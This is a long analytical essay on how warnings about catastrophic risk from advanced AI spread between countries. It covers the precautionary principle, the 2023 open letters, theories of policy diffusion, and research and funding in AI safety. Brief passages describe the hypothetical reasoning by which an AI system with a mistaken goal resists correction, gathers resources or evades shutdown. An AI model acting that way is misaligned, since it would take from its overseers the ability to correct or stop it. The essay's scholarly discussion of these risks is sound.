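# How warnings about advanced AI spread between countries and how countries adopt, resist or change them

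## What precautionary discourse about AI is and where it began

Precautionary discourse about artificial intelligence (AI) consists of speeches, open letters, research and official texts that warn that advanced AI could cause grave or irreversible harm and argue for restraint before that harm is proven. The central worry is that people could build systems they can no longer direct, correct or stop. Until 2023, a fairly small circle of researchers, philosophers and companies discussed this worry. Since then, heads of government have repeated the warning and legislatures have debated it. Some countries created institutions in response, some rejected the warning, and others turned it into an argument about who has access to AI or about harms AI already causes.

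### The precautionary principle

The underlying idea, the precautionary principle, comes from environmental law. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), reports that German environmental policy in the mid-1970s was based on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and that variations later appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The wording is fairly modest, because the measures have to be worth their cost and states apply the approach "according to their capabilities", which gives poorer states some leeway.

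Principle 15 is the standard example of the weak form of the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The strong form moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes an activity, as in the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin. If a factory wants to discharge a new chemical into a river, the weak form lets a regulator restrict the discharge on incomplete evidence, but the regulator still has to make a case. Under the strong form, the factory can't discharge anything until it has shown that the chemical is safe.

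International law is closer to the weak form. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together already give states a legal duty to regulate AI against the possibility of human extinction. This is an ambitious reading, and they concede that a reversed burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. They cite a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice declined to infer one from a precautionary approach.

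The standard objection to the strong form is that restraint has risks too. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market spares some patients its side effects but leaves others untreated. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, therefore argues that the strong form "condemns the very steps that it requires", though he considers the weak form sensible and close to a truism. Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form obliges firms to research the dangers of their products before harm occurs, and does not demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs. His defence works well enough if a firm must produce serious evidence for a regulator to weigh, but if it must show that no appreciable risk exists, it is hard to see how any powerful technology would pass.

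People disagree about whether loss of control over AI is plausible enough for precaution to apply. Even the strong form of the precautionary principle, as its critic Sunstein describes it, covers only risks that reach some threshold of scientific plausibility. Druzin and colleagues place AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, and hold that precaution covers those as well. The Chamber of Progress, a US technology industry group, told California's legislators that such nightmare scenarios had "no basis in reality". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They point out that nobody can verify or falsify such scenarios, only judge how plausible they are. Supporters of precaution answer that waiting may itself be fatal. Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive evidence that "the proof,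 we fear, will kill us" when small island states made the same argument in the climate negotiations of 1991.

A country's general attitude to precaution doesn't predict much either, because governments are precautionary about some things and not others, sometimes for commercial reasons. Sunstein notes that Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. European farmers also invoked precaution against genetically modified crops to hold off American competitors.

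AI warnings draw on the precautionary principle at different strengths. The mildest demand is that developers test their most capable models, which they may still build. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required safety tests and the ability to shut a model down completely, on the grounds that future models might cause catastrophes. This is close to the weak form of the principle, since incomplete evidence justifies a duty but nobody has to prove safety before starting work. A conditional pause goes further by stopping work until developers have put agreed safeguards in place. The full strong form is a prohibition that lasts until someone has shown that the technology is safe. Signatories of an October 2025 open letter demanded this for superintelligence.

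### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, according to the Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Existential risk*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) show in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that both believers and sceptics use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably without defining them.

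Loss of control differs from existential risk. A person could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control by using a fully obedient AI system to design a pathogen. Druzin and colleagues also separate control from alignment, which is whether a system behaves as people intend. Humanity would survive an uncontrollable but well-aligned system, though it would lose much of its freedom to decide. If a misaligned system were still under control, people could correct the damage it did. The disaster in most warnings requires a system that is both uncontrollable and misaligned.

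Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind that disaster step by step. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may pursue a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Whatever the goal, staying switched on and gathering resources will help the system reach it, so it has a reason to resist correction. If the system can also improve its own abilities, and each improvement makes the next one easier, it may soon become more capable than the people trying to correct it. By the time they notice that its goal is wrong, they may be unable to change it. The argument depends on every one of these steps, and each can be challenged.

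People define AGI differently because they disagree about which abilities matter. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* also counts tasks that people value for non-economic reasons but leaves out physical tasks, while a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Some researchers want the definition to cover how a system thinks, others only what it can do. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that no neutral definition is available, since calling behaviour intelligent is partly a judgement that it is good. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) warn in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that the familiar term creates an illusion of consensus. This is a problem for diplomacy because two governments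 can both promise caution about AGI but mean different machines.

### From a 2014 book to two statements in 2023

The fear that machines will take control is as old as the field of AI. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect this to happen at some stage. The modern version of the fear owes most to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's (2014) book, written at Oxford, which has chapters titled "Is the default outcome doom?" and "The control problem". The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a short presentation of the book, gives its central comparison. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and humanity's fate would come to depend in the same way on a machine with greater general intelligence, although people have the advantage of moving first.

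For nine years this remained mostly a specialist argument. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and on 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A longer list of measures for governments included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Because the letter set its limit at a named model, it did not have to define AGI.

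So the letter combined a fairly mild measure, a six-month pause, with a strong-form standard of proof. The worries it listed ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to loss of control over civilisation. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Elon Musk, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the count had reached 27,565 by 5 May, but no pause followed.

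On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the statement said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre kept it short because, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, but not Meta's leaders. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new institutions and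 cooperation on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, and said that AI's existing harms needed attention too.

The sentence sets no deadline or threshold and requires no particular measure, which is probably why the heads of companies that the March letter had asked to stop could sign it. This also made the sentence easy to use abroad. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated it almost word for word to the UN General Assembly that September without committing Britain to a particular law. Later open letters again raised the question of how much to ask for.

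### Three competing framings

The warnings entered a debate in which other people feared different dangers. The *acceleration framing* treats slower AI development as the main danger. Its supporters argue that delay would postpone medical treatments and forgo economic growth, and that a country that holds back its own companies may let a less scrupulous rival take the lead. During the debate over SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would discourage innovation and make AI "too risky" a business in the state. Accelerationists can accept that AI is dangerous, but they also count lost benefits as harms, and Sunstein complained that precautionary reasoning leaves these losses out. Bareis and colleagues treat the ties between Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist investor, and US Vice President JD Vance as a channel for existential-risk thinking. That seems mistaken,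 since accelerationism and existential-risk thinking lead to nearly opposite policies.

Under the *present-harms framing*, AI policy should focus on harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions, surveillance, misinformation, labour abuse and the policing of vulnerable groups. Its proponents include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. They think regulators should begin with these harms because the victims are documented and the companies are identifiable, and many add that talk of extinction distracts from this work. The two camps overlap in places. The first footnote of the Future of Life Institute letter cites a 2021 paper that Gebru co-wrote as evidence that AI poses profound risks.

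According to the *access framing*, a country without advanced chips, data centres or enough trained engineers gains little from AI and has little say over its rules, and restraint designed by the leading countries may make that gap permanent. People who argue this way can accept that AI is dangerous and still question who bears the burden of caution. The argument has a precedent in the United Nations declaration of 1992, through which precaution entered international law as part of a bargain over access. Alongside Principle 15, governments affirmed a right to development, called for the transfer of technology, and warned that some countries' environmental standards could impose unwarranted costs on others, particularly developing countries.

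### Adoption, resistance and reinterpretation

A government can adopt a warning from abroad, accepting both the danger and the case for restraint. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues record. Repeating a phrase is the easiest kind of adoption, and laws or budgets are better evidence that a government has accepted a warning.

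Resistance means rejecting the claim that advanced AI is dangerous or the call for restraint. In January 2025, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI and issued a new one titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence."

Reinterpretation is harder to spot because the words of the warning stay the same while the danger, the culprit or the remedy changes. On 1 November 2023, as Britain opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London about existential threats from AI. She gave the example of an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him.

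## Theories of how a warning moves between countries

Ursula von der Leyen read out the Center for AI Safety's whole sentence warning of extinction in her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September. She credited it to "leading AI developers, academics and experts" and did not name the centre. Her proposals went well beyond the sentence. She called on Parliament and the member states to quickly adopt the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. She also called on governments to create a scientific panel on AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and said the EU would let AI start-ups train models on its supercomputers.

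Scholars of politics and technology have at least five accounts of how an idea spreads between countries, and they explain this quotation differently. All five apply equally well to true and false ideas, so a warning's success abroad is not evidence that the danger is real.

### Policy diffusion

Researchers who study policy diffusion ask whether one government's decision made other governments more likely to decide the same way. Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms. Officials may learn from a policy's results abroad and change their minds about it. They may compete, for example by loosening a rule because companies are moving to a country without it. A stronger state or a lender may coerce them by making trade or money conditional on the policy. Or they may emulate a country they admire, regardless of what the policy achieved there.

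Learning would be the most likely explanation if a country introduced AI safety tests and its officials cited results that another country had already published from its own tests. Diffusion of any kind would look doubtful if governments with little contact had all acted within weeks of GPT-4's release, because they may have been reacting to the release rather than to each other. The theory also suits rules better than warnings, because officials can find out what a testing requirement costs but can't observe an extinction elsewhere and learn from it.

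The extinction statement contained no policy for a government to copy, but another passage of von der Leyen's speech may show diffusion. She noted that seven American technology companies had agreed to voluntary rules, and said the Commission would work with companies so that they followed the AI Act's principles before it came into force. The American agreement was less than two months old and had no results to learn from, which suggests emulation or competition rather than learning. But Thierry Breton, her internal market commissioner, had already proposed a voluntary pact in May, so the idea may not have come from the United States.

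### Epistemic communities

Governments also take up ideas because experts tell them what a problem means. Haas's (1992) introduction to a special issue of *International Organization* defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

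The process begins with uncertainty, often after a crisis, when leaders no longer know which choice serves their own interests. They turn to specialists, who interpret the problem and may rule out some options or even change what leaders take their country's interests to be. If members of this expert community then gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of the routine, and officials in one state pass it to officials in others. Haas adds that experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, with findings that reach the news.

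The studies in Haas's volume measured this influence by comparing policymakers in one country over time, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. The same test would work for AI. The theory would gain support if governments with AI safety researchers among their advisers began to test models for loss of control while otherwise similar governments did not. A government that reversed its policy after an election, while the researchers and their findings stayed the same, would count against it. Haas expects some such cases. G. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the volume, studied the economists who planned the post-war economic settlement and concluded that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict.

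The signatories of the extinction statement probably don't form an epistemic community. They include chief executives with money at stake, and the statement shows only that they agree on a priority. Haas also requires agreement about causes and evidence, and he classes groups with common interests but a disputed knowledge base as interest groups or social movements. The 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed look more like a disputed knowledge base than an agreed one. A smaller group of safety researchers among the signatories might qualify, but Haas's standard is demanding. He expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermines their beliefs about cause and effect, whereas an interest group would carry on.

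Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes researchers for applying the concept mostly to groups of scientists. Doing the same for AI would leave out company staff and policy advocates, who may matter as much.

Haas acknowledges that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen. Von der Leyen may have used the signatories this way. Haas also warns that experts brought in as political cover can still push policy towards goals the leader never had in mind.

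### Norm localisation

Haas attributes the spread of ideas mainly to experts. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), gives the larger role to the people who receive them. In what he calls localisation, local actors rework a foreign idea until it fits local beliefs and practices. He takes this model from histories of Southeast Asia, where rulers borrowed the Hindu idea of a universal sovereign because it raised their standing, but kept the older belief that a ruler had an innate spiritual energy.

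At first these actors resist, because the idea may undermine institutions they value. Then some of them see a use for it and argue for it at home. To do this they need to be credible and can't look like agents of outsiders. They remove the parts that don't fit and combine the rest with an existing norm, which may itself change a little. Finally, the combined norm leads to new policies or institutions, and the local norm gains recognition abroad through its association with the foreign one.

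Acharya tests the theory on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In the early 1990s its members accepted a European idea of common security, under the name "cooperative security", and put ASEAN at the centre of a new security institution for the wider region. In the late 1990s a proposal for "flexible engagement" with one another's internal problems mostly failed, because it clashed with ASEAN's norm of non-interference. Two proposals to one organisation are limited evidence for the theory. ASEAN also admitted Vietnam, Laos and Burma between the two proposals, which may explain part of the difference in outcome.

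The theory would predict AI policy well if, in many countries, a respected local scientist or official presented loss of control over AI as a new case of an older national doctrine, and an existing ministry gained a new task as a result. It would predict poorly if governments copied both the account of the danger and the remedy from abroad, abandoning their own approach.

Von der Leyen's speech fits localisation closely. She kept the wording of the warning but added European remedies. She offered the AI Act as a response, although the Commission had drafted it before anybody signed the statement. She also called it "a blueprint for the whole world", which is the kind of outside recognition Acharya expects at the end of the process. His first stage, resistance, is harder to find because the speech doesn't show whether anyone in the Commission resisted the warning.

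### Securitisation

Politicians who call something a threat to survival may be asking for powers that ordinary politics would refuse them. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea in a 1998 book. In their account, as summarised in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a political actor first presents something as an existential threat to what people value, then demands urgent measures outside the normal rules. The move succeeds if the audience accepts it. When the threat is to humanity as a whole, scholars call this macrosecuritisation.

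According to this theory, a warning might change when it crosses a border because a danger to the nation usually has an obvious enemy, unlike a danger to humanity, and people rally more easily to the nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who blames rivalry between great powers for the failure of earlier attempts to treat global dangers as threats to everyone. They add that national fears sometimes help other countries too. For example, if the United States made its companies guard their models against Chinese theft, this would also keep the models from terrorists.

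A securitising move can also be aimed at a foreign audience. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of American attempts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. These attempts will succeed only if European companies and governments accept that description.

A government that cited loss of control over AI to justify secrecy, emergency powers or a state takeover of laboratories would be securitising AI in the full sense. Securitisation theory would explain little about a government that answered the same warning with reporting duties that a parliament had debated and amended.

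Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for such moves in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and from CNN and the New York Times. They separate threat identification, which names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, from risk management, which looks for underlying causes of harm and relies on regulation and safety margins. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, fell under threat identification, with 696 references to China. President Biden's 2023 executive order fell under risk management.

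| Share of all coded passages in the document | Security commission's report (2019) | Biden's executive order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The contrast is large, but a security commission and an order to civilian agencies would probably differ in this way on almost any subject. The twenty-five texts also all come from one country, so they can't show how a warning travels between countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend risk management over threat identification. They work for an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, and that organisation also supported the research.

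They class the extinction statement as threat identification on behalf of humanity because it mentions extinction and, in their reading, goes beyond conventional risk management. That is debatable, because the statement includes no adversary and no call for exceptional measures, and "mitigating" a risk is a risk-management term. Von der Leyen's use of the statement was milder still. She repeated the warning of an existential threat and then asked Parliament to finish an ordinary law by the ordinary procedure, so at most she made the first half of a securitising move.

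### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes this definition from a 2015 text. People first come to share a picture of the good future that technology will bring. Leaders present it in speeches and strategies, and budgets, agencies and laws then make it durable. After that, officials judge new ideas by how well they fit the picture, and some options stop occurring to them.

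If this theory is right, a reader of a country's older AI strategies could predict how it would change a foreign warning. There is some evidence of such national differences. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe an earlier comparison, by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they linked it to different political and economic futures. If a government dropped a long-standing vision within weeks of an election, that would cast serious doubt on the theory, because institutions are supposed to keep such visions stable.

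Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos. *The Problem* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction. Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationism, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, represents the critics of present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each manifesto treats the future as settled unless people adopt its preferred remedy. MIRI proposes an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, Andreessen proposes free markets, and DAIR proposes control by the affected communities, who may also refuse to build a system. They also find similar assumptions in the policies of the EU and five countries, and recommend rules that regulators adjust as they see how systems perform in use.

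Three texts are a small base for conclusions about three movements, let alone six governments. MIRI is also among the most pessimistic groups in the field and can't represent everyone who signed the extinction statement. The charge of determinism seems unfair to MIRI too, since an organisation that wants governments to stop superintelligence must think they can. A larger gap, which Oldenburg and Papyshev admit, is that they don't know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. They suggest interviews to find out. Their study therefore shows that the manifestos and policies resemble each other, but this resemblance could have arisen without any transmission.

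The passage on AI in von der Leyen's speech directly follows one on European competitiveness. It begins with the benefits, from better healthcare to higher productivity, and describes Europe as a "global pioneer" of citizens' rights in the digital world. The idea of Europe as a rule-maker long predates the extinction statement, which gave her a reason to call that role urgent.

### Which account explains the quotation

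Localisation explains most of what is on record. The best evidence is the *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, a summit of large economies, which she gave in New Delhi three days before the speech. In it, she proposed the same panel on the model of the IPCC and presented the EU as the first to have drafted an AI law. She did not mention extinction, but said that "even the makers and inventors of AI" were calling on politicians to regulate. She could therefore present most of her programme without the extinction warning, and she seems to have wanted its signatories mainly for their authority. Localisation explains the remedies she attached to the warning, but not why she picked it from among many. The fame of its signatories is a better explanation for that choice.

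Bareis and colleagues treat the quotation as a sign that the catastrophe narrative is already producing policy decisions and locking governments in. The speech doesn't support so strong a claim, because the AI Act predated the statement and the offer of supercomputers had nothing to do with preventing extinction. The statement is more likely to have influenced the proposed scientific panel, although the panel's obvious model was the climate panel.

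Dated drafts of the speech would help a good deal in deciding between these theories. Localisation is right if a speechwriter took the sentence from a newspaper and placed it in front of a finished list of proposals. Haas's account would be stronger if advisers in touch with the signatories had briefed the Commission over the summer and the proposals had changed afterwards. Records of meetings and interviews with the drafters could show whether this happened. Requests for exceptional powers that somebody later cut would support securitisation, while working papers that assessed American or British measures would suggest policy diffusion. Testing the theory of imaginaries would require speeches from a longer period, to see whether the Commission made the same promises before May 2023.

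Comparing countries could test more than studying a single speech could. Officials in Washington, Beijing, London and New Delhi could all read the same sentence on the same day, so differences in how they used it must come largely from the people and institutions that received it.

### The argument that AGI is a myth

The five theories leave open whether the warning deserves to spread. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks it does not. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the Journal of Cyber Policy, describes AGI as an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), about an earlier version of the article, gives two of his reasons. He thinks people wrongly credit machines with human-like goals, desires and an urge to survive. He also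 thinks they wrongly assume that a system with superior powers of calculation would gain unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

Mueller argues that the myth diverts resources and attention from the immediate risks of particular AI applications, as supporters of the present-harms framing also say. He adds that it creates widespread fear, which can lead to overregulation and central control of the digital economy and so reduce innovation and competition. If he is right, the governments that changed the warning most may have served their citizens best.

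The usual argument for loss of control can be defended against the charge of anthropomorphism, because it rests on how useful staying switched on is for almost any goal, which doesn't require machines to have feelings. A related dispute is whether language models think at all. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* criticises a Nature article that takes the functionalist view that observers should judge a system's intelligence by what it does, because they can't know its inner experience. The critic regards thought in these machines as an illusion and asks for clear descriptions of what they do. A regulator could accept either position, because a model evading shutdown in tests would be a reason to act whether or not it was thinking.

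The lack of an agreed definition does not show that AGI is a myth. *The wicked nature of AGI* (2025) treats this lack as a mark of a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for problems that nobody can formulate definitively. Governments regularly deal with such problems, including poverty. But "AGI" would be a poor trigger for a law, because a law needs a trigger that a court can apply.

Mueller's point about power is harder to answer. Even a very capable system needs electricity, money and people's cooperation, and anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain how it would get them. Much depends on how far companies and governments connect AI systems to accounts, networks and machinery, which they can still change.

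Whether the warning leads to overbroad regulation depends on what the rule requires. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and that pharmaceutical and aviation companies routinely face similar duties. They think a government that wanted to register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability would probably have to convince people first that AI is a security threat. Mueller's worry about central control applies much more strongly to that kind of control than to a reporting requirement.

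## Who spreads the warnings: evidence from signatures, publications and funding

A *carrier* is a person, organisation or document that takes a warning from one country or institution to another. In 2023 the most visible carriers of the warning about AI were the signatories of two open letters, but they drew on a field of research that already had its own forums, training programmes and donors. Since then company executives and employees have become more prominent, and governments have set up scientific panels. Signatures, papers and grants are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to find out whether any of them persuaded a government.

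### The AI safety field

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community formed and what keeps it together. They examined four of its activities: building an online community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community. Its members share an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers) and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now). In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into these causes. His fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived.

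Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student at an American university. The student joins a group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums, and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and keeps reading safety papers from the forums in the evenings. A new employee has brought the idea into the company, so nobody has to persuade it from outside. The same thing can happen at a university or a ministry. Because the example is hypothetical, it shows how people could spread the warning but is not evidence of how many do.

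Ahmed and colleagues call the field an epistemic community, but in a looser sense than Haas, who also required agreed standards of evidence. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the field would meet that requirement. None of the ten papers it examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Ten papers are too few to judge a field by, and a larger study is under way.

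The field's distance from universities may be part of the reason. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual world and so escaped academia's baggage, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. A forum post can reach readers in any country on the day its author finishes it, but officials who read it have no referee's report to help them judge how far to trust it.

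### What researchers publish

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, measured the field's growth in academic research. They used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, the 69,290 papers with usable abstracts that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A first pass kept every paper that might be about AI safety or AI ethics, and a second removed those in which the subject was a side issue. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Ethics meant work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

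Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. That year they overtook ethics papers, whose share had stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. The fastest growth came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580. Most of this research therefore appeared after the open letters of 2023 and can't have spread the warning to that year's speeches and summits. The publicity and the arrival of language models they could study may both have drawn researchers to the subject.

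Few of the papers are directly about the catastrophes in the public warnings. Nearly three quarters deal with interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of 2,182 safety papers deal mainly with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The real share is probably higher, because Silva and Oduro gave each paper a single main subject, so a paper on spotting deception inside a model could count as interpretability. They also left out preprints, workshops and company reports. Even so, a government looking for peer-reviewed evidence about loss of control would have found little at these conferences.

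Silva and Oduro are concerned with whose injuries count as a safety problem. Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 11% of the safety papers and 78% of the ethics papers, and no safety paper names Black or African-diaspora communities. They conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The 11% figure partly reflects their coding rules, which did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be recorded as mentioning no such harm. Their better evidence is a handful of papers which found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English. The researchers presented even these findings as ethics. If the field separates safety from ethics this way, a country that adopts the field's account of danger may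 adopt the same division.

The conference study has no figures by country. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, part of an online almanac of research, counts articles by the location of their authors' organisations:

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
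| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13 |

These shares imply a world total of about 56,000 articles, many times the number Silva and Oduro found at the ten conferences they studied. The almanac must therefore count a much wider range of articles, many of which probably have nothing to do with loss of control. In a companion analysis, *Still a drop in the bucket*, the observatory calls its numbers fuzzy estimates and says that Chinese organisations are less prominent in AI safety than in AI research overall. That comparison covers only articles with an English title or abstract, so it leaves out work that Chinese researchers publish only in Chinese. The table does show that the Chinese and Indian governments can consult safety researchers at home without having to rely on American ones.

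Governments that consult researchers may hear from one of two fairly separate groups, those who work on AI safety or those who work on AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and mapped their co-authorships. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the groups. The separation grew when they removed the best-connected authors from the map. The groups seem to overlap more in subject matter, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, according to the study's keyword scores.

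### Who pays

Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), an American organisation that mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The organisation committed more in August 2026 than in all of 2025.

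The stated reason for the hurry is that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving's head of AI grants cites rapid progress, AI companies' revenue growth and personal daily use of AI. The funder also pays for some of the evidence behind such forecasts. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, is to receive $68 million over three years. The funding doesn't make Epoch's data wrong, but officials who hear the same forecast from a think tank, a training programme and a research group should check whether all three share a donor.

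The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, which itself makes grants, lists thirteen funders with rough amounts. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and a little over half of what the funders expect to give in 2026. Some of the money is counted twice because one funder sometimes gives through another. There are also fewer independent donors than funds. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, together paid for the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both also support a newer fund, Lightcone Commons.

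Some of the money comes from Europe. Macroscopic is Swiss, Astralis has a British and a Swedish arm, and a Berlin foundation set up by the investor Jan Beckers promised in September 2026 to give €50 million over three to seven years. Manifund doesn't sort grantees by country, but its examples suggest the work remains concentrated in a few places. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field and made 1,276 small grants by November 2026, moved its headquarters to San Francisco that year. All fifteen jobs the OpenAI Foundation was advertising that November were also in San Francisco.

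Very little of the listed money is for spreading the warnings between countries. Astralis is the main exception. It funds safety work and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and lists the Singapore AI Safety Hub as a grantee. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants, worth $450,000 together, for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries meet. Kairos, which supports university groups and other routes into the field, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. The dialogues may have other donors, but the difference suggests that funders give recruitment a much higher priority than diplomacy.

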